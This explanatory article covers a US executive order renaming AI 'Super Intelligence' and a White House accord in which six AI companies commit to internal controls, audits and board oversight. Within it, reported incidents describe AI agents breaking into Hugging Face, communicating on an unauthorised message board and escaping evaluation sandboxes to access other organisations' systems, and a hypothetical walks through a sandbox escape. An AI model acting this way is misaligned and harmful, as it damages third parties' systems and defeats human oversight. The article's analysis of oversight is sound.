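Trump justified the change by saying that the technology has outgrown its old name. The order, as Giella quotes it, describes American technologies that "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that phrase in 1955, in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order also says that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human ..." and help people do things in science and medicine that were previously impossible. The White House fact sheet similarly says that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

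These reasons concern frontier models. The rule itself applies to everything that federal law calls AI, including a great deal of ordinary software.

Executive departments and agencies, including the State, Energy and Justice departments, must follow the order. It does not bind Congress, the federal courts, state governments or private companies. Companies are free to use either term, so Tesla may write "SI" in a quarterly filing and Amazon's chief executive may say "AI" on an earnings call.

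Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, lists the materials in which agencies must make the switch:

- official correspondence
- public communications
- websites
- reports
- policy documents
- other non-statutory materials, meaning documents whose wording Congress has not fixed in a law

Agencies must do this "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents put phrases like this in many orders because an order cannot override a statute. Stanciuc reads the phrase as an admission that the order may not reach very far. It matters most where Congress has already chosen the words. For example, the chapter of federal law that defines AI also provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. An agency can write about the committee's work on "SI", but it can't change the committee's legal name.

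The order also applies only to new documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do earlier presidential actions and other historical documents. An agency can leave a 2024 report on AI unchanged, but a new report on the same subject should use "Super Intelligence". To add the new term to an old regulation, an agency has to amend the regulation separately.

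### Which systems count as Super Intelligence

The order uses an existing legal definition. It gives the name Super Intelligence to the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress wrote that definition for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a law about federal support for AI research.

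The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can work toward objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

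Neither sentence sets a minimum level of ability. The research definition consists almost entirely of such a minimum, based on how far a system surpasses the best humans and in how many fields. The table shows how both definitions apply to four systems.

| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Superintelligence in the research sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from the messages users report | Yes. It predicts which messages are junk and moves them out of the inbox. | No. It does one narrow task. |
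| A bank's loan-scoring model | Yes. It predicts who will repay and recommends whether to lend. | No. It does one narrow task. |
| A frontier model | Yes. It answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks that people set. | Not on the usual view, although people dispute it. |
| A hypothetical machine that outthinks every human in every field | Yes, if it can work toward objectives that people give it. | Yes. |

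The spam filter meets every part of the statutory definition. People have given it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in messages, along with users' reports of which ones were junk, and builds a statistical model of what junk looks like. It then uses the model to decide which new messages reach the inbox, which is a virtual environment. A filter that misjudged half of its messages would still qualify. One that only blocked a fixed list of addresses probably would not, because it has no model and does no analysis of its own.

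The loan-scoring model affects people's lives more than the spam filter does, since its recommendation can decide whether someone buys a house. It is still no closer to the research definition, because it can't explain a poem or plan a journey, even though it may predict defaults better than any loan officer.

A frontier model can do all of those things, so it is the only one of the four whose fit with the research definition people seriously debate. In December 2026, Giella still described superintelligence as typically a hypothetical form of intellect, so no existing model qualifies under that usage.

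The hypothetical machine is the clearest case of superintelligence in the research sense, but it is the only one of the four that might fall outside the order's definition. The statute refers to objectives that humans define, so a machine that could pursue only its own goals would arguably not be AI under the statute, and therefore not Super Intelligence either. The word "can" makes this unlikely to matter much, because a machine able to work on human objectives meets the definition even if it sometimes does something else. Bostrom also allowed for a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, and lawyers could argue about whether that is "machine-based".

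### The proposal for a legal definition

The borrowed definition may be temporary. In the order, Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to submit proposed legislation. According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis by a privacy and AI lawyer, Kratsios was to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence, consider changes to references to AI in existing statutes, and recommend any further action by the executive branch.

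He had two broad options for the definition. He could keep the existing one and propose that Congress change only the name, or he could write a narrower one for the most capable systems. Changing only the name would make the statutes match the agencies' vocabulary, and spam filters would be Super Intelligence under the statutes, as they already are under the order. A narrower definition would fit the order's stated reasons better, since those are about frontier models. But it would exclude most of the software that agencies now have to call "SI", and federal law would still need a word for that software.

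To anticipate the proposal, Wiley Rein examined Kratsios's speech to the United Nations Security Council on September 23, the day after Trump's own. Kratsios spoke of the technology's promise for economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued that governments should not create new international bodies that could hold back innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. The firm expects these points to form the basis of the proposal. But they concern how to govern the technology and give little idea of how Kratsios would define it.

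The firm also lists laws that a new definition could affect. Besides the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, they include the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research, and the laws that authorize AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

The 60 days ended on Saturday, November 28, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. No report of a finished proposal seems to have appeared by December 6, when Giella still gave the statute's definition as the order's meaning of the term. Kratsios could have submitted a draft without publishing it, so the lack of reports is not good evidence that he was late. A draft would change nothing by itself, because only Congress can amend the statutes.

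### How federal agencies have used the new name

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards and risk-management guidelines for AI, was one of the first agencies to respond. By October 2 it had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term, according to Wiley Rein. Many companies base their own AI policies on NIST's guidelines, so its wording has more influence than that of most agencies.

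On October 8, the day Trump called people who say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, White House staff were still using the phrase, according to an Axios report cited in Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

On October 14, the Department of Energy issued guidance to its staff confirming that the order applies to the department's official materials and that nobody has to update content published earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026).

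Giella judged that agencies were mostly complying by December, but she found several using both terms. On its web page for Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department introduces the initiative as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects listed have "AI" in their names.

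Not all of this mixed usage breaks the order. If the State Department wrote the lower part of its page before September 29, it may leave those sentences as they are. The Energy projects have titles such as "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS). An agency can describe such a project in the new vocabulary without renaming it, and replacing "AI" with "SI" in the title would make it no longer match the acronym. Readers of either page still have to work out that the two terms refer to the same technology.

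The new term has also spread to the names of government bodies. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Department of Justice has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, co-chaired by Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. Giella treats the two as one body and attributes guidance from the Justice Department to Clayton's group.

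That guidance, from December 3, is the most consequential use of the new term so far. The Department of Justice (2026) explained in it how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". A compliance program is the rules, checks and training a company uses to try to keep its staff within the law, and prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to bring charges. The department used "SI" throughout its announcement, in phrases such as "SI misconduct" and "SI-enabled threats".

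*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and that the department wrote it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Companies should be ready to show prosecutors which tools they use to track risks, what they have authorized their systems to do, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. A program that gives enough attention and resources to the risks may earn a company credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a program works.

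Reporters interpreted the memo's key term differently. Smalley inserted "[artificial intelligence]" after "SI" when she quoted the memo, which matches the order. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) described super intelligence as the department's term for "advanced AI", which is narrower.

The difference could matter to a regional bank whose only AI is a loan-scoring model. Under the order's definition, the bank uses SI, and prosecutors looking into unlawful lending could ask how it supervises the model. If its compliance officer believes that "SI" means only advanced systems, she may ignore the guidance, thinking it is meant for OpenAI and Google. The bank would then have less to show prosecutors, who will consider how well its leaders understood the risks.

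### Trump's pledge to go further

On October 27, Trump promised on Truth Social to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents "and everything else". He called the phrase inaccurate, urged *The Wall Street Journal* to write "SI" instead, and said his administration would act "in short order". EconoTimes reported that he gave no date and did not explain how the change would be enforced.

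The order covers only the executive branch, so he can't use it to carry out the wider promise. He could extend it to more of the government's own paperwork, for instance by telling agencies to revise old documents, which they may now leave unchanged. Extending it to newspapers and companies would be much harder, because the First Amendment protects private speech from the government. A court would very probably strike down a rule about which word a newspaper may print for a technology.

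He was still defending the name on December 4, when he called it "a much more accurate term". He also said, "Sometimes it might be too super", and "we have to be a little bit careful with that." In those remarks he moved from discussing the word to discussing the technology's power, an easy shift to make when the official name for all AI is also a claim about how capable it is.

### California and Congress

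California rejected the new name within a day. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed order N-10-26, under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described the order as "declaring the obvious", and Newsom added that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House".

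Trump's order applies to federal agencies and Newsom's to Californian ones, so the orders do not conflict in law, although the two men disagree and Giella writes that Newsom's order directly contradicts Trump's. Under the two orders, a company in California will receive letters about "SI" from Washington and about "AI" from Sacramento.

Newsom signed several AI laws on the same day that all use the old term. One bars employers from relying on AI alone when deciding to discipline or dismiss a worker. Another requires the makers of tools that help doctors reach decisions to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias in those tools.

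Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in a post on X on December 1 that Congress would not call AI "SI" starting in 2027, Giella reports. He made an exception for a frontier language model that reaches or comes close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu would keep the term close to its research meaning, whereas the order applies it to all AI.

The order does not bind Congress, and Lieu cannot guarantee what the other 534 members will write. His statement matters more for the legislation Trump requested, because a statutory definition of Super Intelligence needs a majority in both chambers. If many members share his view, they might accept a narrow definition for the most capable systems but not a general replacement of "AI".

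Two other members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, had already proposed a ban on what they called "artificial superintelligence". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the bill on September 23, the day after Trump's speech and six days before he signed the order, so the bill cannot have been a reply to it.

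In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define the term in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing the US government.

The first part sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, because a system that only matched human performance would qualify. Spam filters and loan-scoring models would still be legal, but some frontier models might not be, depending on how a court read "a broad range". People who built a banned system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules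 in place.

Sanders repeated his call for a ban in the first week of December, when he declared AI a national emergency. By then the Department of Energy was paying scientists to advance "Super Intelligence". The department funds many kinds of AI, most of which would probably fall outside the bill. But a reader who took the department's term and the bill's term to mean the same thing would conclude that the government was funding research that a senator wanted to punish with prison.

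### Contracts, standards and state laws

Lawyers who advise companies have worried more about having two names in use at once than about the new name. Dickey expects organizations to see "SI" in material from federal agencies while "AI" remains in statutes, state laws, contracts, internal policies and the questionnaires they send to suppliers. The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others, and she thinks companies need a way to manage both vocabularies more than they need to replace every "AI" in their files. Wiley Rein says federal language could also diverge from international industry standards and corporate governance rules. The firm also expects the new term to appear in solicitations, the documents agencies use to invite companies to bid for government work.

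Suppose an agency asks bidders whether their product contains Super Intelligence. A small company sells payroll software with a fraud detector that learns from past payments. Its sales manager knows the term from news stories about machines that outthink humanity, so he answers no. Under the order's definition the right answer is yes, because the detector makes predictions that influence whether a payment goes through. The company has unintentionally given the government a false answer, which it probably would not have done if the agency had asked about AI.

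An employer that operates nationwide could have a similar problem with its own records. If it uses software to score its workers' performance, the new Californian law on dismissals treats that software as AI, while a federal agency that buys its services may ask about its use of SI. The employer needs one inventory of its systems that covers both terms, and staff who search the company's policies for only one of them will miss some of the rules.

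Companies can deal with most of this today by stating in their contracts that "AI" includes anything the federal government calls "Super Intelligence". For now the two terms have the same scope in federal use, so the clause has no practical effect. It becomes risky if it refers to Super Intelligence "as defined by federal law" and Congress later changes the definition. For example, a contract might use the federal definition and require a supplier to report every security failure in its "SI systems". If Congress then limited the term to frontier models, the supplier could stop reporting failures in its loan-scoring software, even though neither side had changed the contract.

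## What the White House accord asks of AI companies

Trump's order changed what federal agencies call the technology. On the same day, he signed the accord, in which six companies promised to supervise their most capable models through internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, weeks after urging Trump to reject a stricter arrangement.

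### The oversight body that three signatories opposed

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed the stricter arrangement, an oversight body that AI companies would pay for and that would set safety standards for high-risk models. It would have resembled the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them.

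On September 4, two outlets reported that Zuckerberg had argued against an AI regulatory agency in a private call with Trump. According to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026), he warned that "even a month" could put the American lead over China at risk. Charles (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Told Trump How He Felt About Possible AI Regulatory Agency*, described the agency as the White House's own plan.

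Musk and Huang lobbied the president too. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that all three men had approached Trump separately over several weeks. They feared the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also objected to its membership and how it would operate, and preferred to keep the existing rules.

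*Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) called the proposal a federal oversight body, while *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator* (Abdullahi, 2026) called it an industry-funded regulator, which is closer to what Hassabis proposed. The three men were therefore opposing a form of self-regulation, though one with a shared rule-maker that could have told their companies what to do.

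The White House did not pursue the idea after they objected, but Trump might have rejected it even without their objections. His advisers already disagreed. 정 reports that Wiles and Bessent wanted stronger oversight, while Sacks recommended as little regulation as possible. Trump thought that slowing AI development would help China and that the government could manage the industry with the powers it had.

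### A draft that began at a state dinner

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the lunch. Gold, who writes for the news site Semafor, cited an unnamed source familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed the story, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

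After the dinner, Zuckerberg talked to Huang about principles that the executives could bring to their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it among the other guests. Politico confirmed the account with five unnamed people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

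Zuckerberg's leading role is fairly well established because two newsrooms arrived at the same account. Anonymous sources may still have had reasons to credit or blame him, and it is less clear how much of the final wording is his.

If the account is right, the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week, which may help explain why it is so short. Its design also fits what Zuckerberg had argued for. Each company runs its own controls and finds its own auditor, whereas Hassabis's proposal would have had one body set standards for everyone.

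Amodei signed the accord although he had reportedly raised safety concerns during the talks. Afterwards he told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*, Associated Press).

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", but they probably hoped for different things to follow, since Amodei had been calling for more government oversight and Zuckerberg had been arguing against a new regulator. Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Basu reports that Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

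### Who signed and who did not

Seven people signed the accord: Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Most other reports call the same text the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

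Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. Both companies develop their own models and rent computing power to other AI developers. Because Microsoft did not sign, the accord does not cover its new models, although it does cover those from xAI, a much smaller company.

The accord also leaves out most of Nvidia's business, even though Nvidia signed it. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia develops some models, but it mostly sells chips, and the accord places no conditions on who may buy them or how buyers may use them.

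### Internal controls

The signatories' first promise is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. Capabilities are what a model can do, and alignment is how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the passage, which names "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". For instance, a company should notice if a new model can help someone make a nerve agent. The companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

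Each company's own staff run these controls and report to the board committee described in the fourth layer. The company decides nearly everything else. The signatories did not agree on a level at which a capability becomes dangerous, or on what must happen when a model reaches it. One company might stop training, another might add safeguards, and a third might release the model anyway. As Stan points out, the accord also sets no timeline, so a company that has not yet built its controls has not missed a deadline.

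The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three signatories. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment during testing. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

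Because these incidents happened during testing, the meaning of "unintended" matters. Companies measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to hack, so they intend an attack on a practice server but not the same attack on a hospital's server. It is less clear whether the word applies when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, because the criminal intends the break-in and the company does not. The clause probably covers this case, since the companies are making the promise, but the wording is ambiguous.

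Suppose one of the six companies is testing a new model in a sandbox, a set of computers that should have no connection to the outside world. The engineers forgot to close one connection. The model finds it, reaches the internet and logs in to a small firm's server by guessing the password. Monitoring software flags the traffic six hours later, and an engineer ends the test. The accord does not require the company to tell the small firm about the intrusion.

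### The team that checks the controls

Under the second layer, each company must assign some of its own staff to confirm that the first layer works as it should. This team must also make sure the company fixes any problems. Its findings also go to the board committee.

In the sandbox case, the team would ask why the connection was open and why the alarm took six hours. It might find that nobody reads the alerts at night. It could then tell the engineers to close the connection and arrange a night shift.

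It is less certain whether the engineers have to obey the team. The signatories promised to "empower" it without listing its powers, so one company might let it block a release while another only lets it write a memo. The accord also doesn't require the team to be separate from the people who built the controls. A team head who reports to the executive in charge of the launch may find it hard to insist on a delay.

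### The outside auditor

As a third layer, each company must work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The auditor's reports also go to the board committee.

That phrase limits what the auditor has to find out. A control can operate as its designers intended and still be inadequate. For example, a company might test whether its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but ask only in English. The auditor could confirm that the company ran the test on every new version and recorded every answer, even if the model would still explain everything in Portuguese. To catch that, the auditor would have to judge whether the test was good enough, which the accord does not clearly require.

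Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or limit the assessment so narrowly that it misses the main risks. Customers might then take a favorable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

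Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from the stricter standards she recommends. Her criticism is still easy to check against the text, which has no rules on any of these points.

She also distinguishes two kinds of expertise that the accord treats as alternatives. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's management, controls and records. Desai thinks a credible assessment needs both. AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA recently tried to combine them in a joint offering that pairs a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

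The accord has the same basic structure as financial auditing for companies listed on American stock exchanges, but none of the rules on auditors' appointment, oversight and independence. A listed company has internal controls over its accounts, usually an internal audit department, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law has required the committee, rather than management, to appoint the outside auditor. A public oversight board registers and inspects the accounting firms, which may not sell certain consulting services to companies whose accounts they audit.

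In the sandbox case, what an evaluator found would depend on the contract. An evaluator hired only to review protections against biological weapons would not examine the sandbox. One with a broader assignment could test the connection, read the alert logs and perhaps find that the engineers had closed the connection in one test environment but left it open in eleven others. The company might reply that those eleven were outside the agreed scope. Desai describes a similar dispute over a security flaw and argues that the evaluator must be free to stand by the evidence.

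Trump seemed doubtful about outsiders examining AI models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the lunch, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adding that the models were very complex. Yet under the accord, six companies have to allow roughly this kind of examination.

The accord set no deadline for the external auditor, but the Trump administration has since put some pressure on the companies. Officials from its AI task force met all six signatories and set a deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

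### The board committee

The fourth layer requires each company to designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems the staff and auditors identify. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Zuckerberg told reporters that the boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors".

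The committee investigating the sandbox might receive three reports that disagree. The engineers write that they have closed the connection, and the internal team confirms it, but the outside evaluator writes that eleven others are still open. The directors can then insist that the company close the other eleven before it tests another model, which they would not have known to do from the engineers' report alone. The strongest argument for the four layers is that a mistake has to get past several groups of people, at least one of them from outside the company.

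But those groups can all be wrong in the same way, and the directors depend on what the others tell them. If the evaluator never examined the sandbox, the committee would receive two reassuring reports and have little reason to ask for more.

The accord also does not define "independent". A director who does not work for the company may still owe the seat to its chief executive. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that is supposed to supervise the company's models.

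The signatories did not promise to publish any of the reports or send them to the government, although they wrote that the four layers would give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. In the sandbox case, the engineers, the internal team, the evaluator and the directors could all do their jobs properly without the public or the owner of the server hearing about the break-in.

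### Regular meetings and possible laws

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. These meetings could eventually fill some of the accord's gaps, such as which tests to run before releasing a model that is good at hacking, or what makes an auditor independent. The accord does not include a schedule or a process for settling disagreements among the six competitors. If the companies wanted to delay their releases together, they would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

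Trump described further supervision that is not in the text. He said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. A few days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, which may have been what he had in mind.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. None of them promised to support a bill. "These steps" are the four layers, so a law that only codified them would require controls and audits but would not let the government block a dangerous model.

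There was little sign of such a law at the time. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### What the companies were already doing

All six companies had published their own safety policies before they signed. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying these models at an acceptable level. The first company piloted one in September 2023, and METR counts twelve companies that have them. The twelve include Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord.

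These policies are much more detailed than the accord. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises responsibility for them, while the accord deals mainly with responsibility.

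Much of the first layer was therefore familiar. The companies' policies already covered cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Many also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to add protections or hold a model back. The accord has no thresholds, so on this point it is weaker than what several signatories had already promised. It adds more in its clause on hacking, where all six companies took responsibility for what their models do to other people's computers. The older policies were mostly about what people might do with a model, although some also considered models that act against their developers' wishes.

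Some companies also had staff who could do part of the second layer's work. Under their 2025 policies, OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both mainly judged risks and safeguards, often before a release. The accord's team has to check whether the controls work. A company could give both tasks to the same people, but they would then be checking the results of their own advice.

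The third layer is the largest change. According to METR, the companies that wrote the first three policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said only that they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards. Anthropic later promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its policy's main procedures. Companies had also invited outside groups to test particular models or investigate particular failures. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Under the accord, all six companies must have an outsider examine their controls, including companies that had never promised this. But they could keep the results private, unlike METR's findings, which are public.

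OpenAI already had something like the fourth layer. Since 2024, its board has had an independent Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release over safety concerns. The committee could take on the accord's work with few changes. A company without one could create a committee or give the job to the directors who already oversee its accounts. The second option would be quicker, but those directors may know much more about revenue than about safety risks such as a model escaping its sandbox.

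## What "morally binding" means and how far it binds

Trump told reporters after the September 29 lunch that the accord was "morally binding". Duball noted that he announced no way of enforcing it, and Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from the companies. People usually call a promise morally binding when breaking it would be wrong, even if nobody could punish the person who broke it. Trump was therefore saying that the executives had a duty to keep their word, while implying that no court would make them.

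In the remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026), he also said the accord was "almost like a constitution in a way", pointed out that he had signed it as president, and called it "a form of protection".

The accord is more like the unwritten customs that grow up around a constitution than like the United States Constitution itself. Courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, but if one of the six companies abandoned the accord, they would have nothing to strike down. George Washington left the presidency after two terms, and for more than 140 years no successor served a third, although no law forbade it. Franklin Roosevelt then won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, and in 1951 the Twenty-second Amendment turned the custom into law. A purely moral rule can evidently last a long time. The accord is harder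 to check than the two-term custom, however, because almost nobody outside an AI company can see whether its internal controls work, while every voter could see whether a president was running for a third term.

### Law, contract, reputation and conscience

A promise can bind the person who makes it in at least four ways. A law may require the same thing, so that a public authority can punish a breach. A contract may give the other side a right to sue. Reputation binds someone who would lose customers, staff or political favor by breaking his word. Conscience binds someone who would keep his word even if nobody would find out.

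The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino, so a signatory does not break the law merely by failing to hire an auditor. It may still be liable for any harm that follows. If a model under test breaks into a small firm's server, the firm may be able to sue over the intrusion, regardless of what the developer promised at the White House. OpenAI already faces a class action of this kind over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely on California's computer fraud statute and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Their case, which Duball described the day after the signing, does not depend on the accord.

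The accord looks even less like a contract. American courts normally require each side to give or promise something. The companies promised controls and audits, but the published terms contain no promise by the government in return, and a judge would struggle to enforce a word as vague as "robust". Customers could write enforceable promises into their own contracts. A hospital buying an AI service, for example, could require the seller to keep an outside auditor and share the findings, and could sue if the seller failed to do so. Without such a clause, customers have little to rely on. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) told employers that the pact names no auditors and has no legal force.

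Conscience is harder to assess, because it belongs to people and the promises concern companies. Musk or Pichai may feel bound by his signature, but a successor would inherit the document without having given his word. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. The first objection is irrelevant, because the executives made the promise, not their models. The second is unfair to some of the signatories. Amodei had been asking for stricter oversight for weeks, so he would probably want his models tested even without an accord. But this means the accord adds least for the signatories with the strongest consciences, and the public can't tell which of the six would behave well unobserved.

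### When a public promise can lead to a lawsuit

When a company tells customers or investors that it is keeping a voluntary promise, that promise can gain legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog traced how the agency applied this power to privacy policies. Few American companies had to publish a privacy policy at first, but once they published one, the FTC treated a broken promise in it as deception.

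The same reasoning could apply to the accord. If an AI company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had hired none, the statement would be false and might well influence buyers. A company that merely called itself "committed to safety" would run much less risk, because nobody can prove the phrase false.

A company's statements about corporate responsibility can have legal consequences. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued it for false advertising. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, so false-advertising law could apply to them. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

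Federal enforcement seems unlikely for now. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. State attorneys general do not answer to Trump, and they enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws.

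California went further exactly a year before the accord, when Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A signatory could make its moral promise of an outside audit legally binding by including the audit in its Californian framework, though the accord doesn't require this.

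Investors can also sue under securities law, which prohibits false statements about facts that matter to someone buying or selling shares. But courts often dismiss suits over general expressions of good intention. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had violated, because such a code is "inherently aspirational". A court would probably treat "We value independent audits" the same way, but it would not excuse "Our auditor found no serious weakness" on those grounds if the auditor had found one.

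The risk is greatest in the prospectus for a public share offering, because investors can often sue the company over a material misstatement there without proving that it meant to deceive them. Any description of Anthropic's audits in its prospectus would therefore need to be accurate. The prospectus already warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over the company's chatbot, Duball reports, citing Reuters.

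In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, company law requires directors themselves to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people had died after eating contaminated products, and the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors to proceed.

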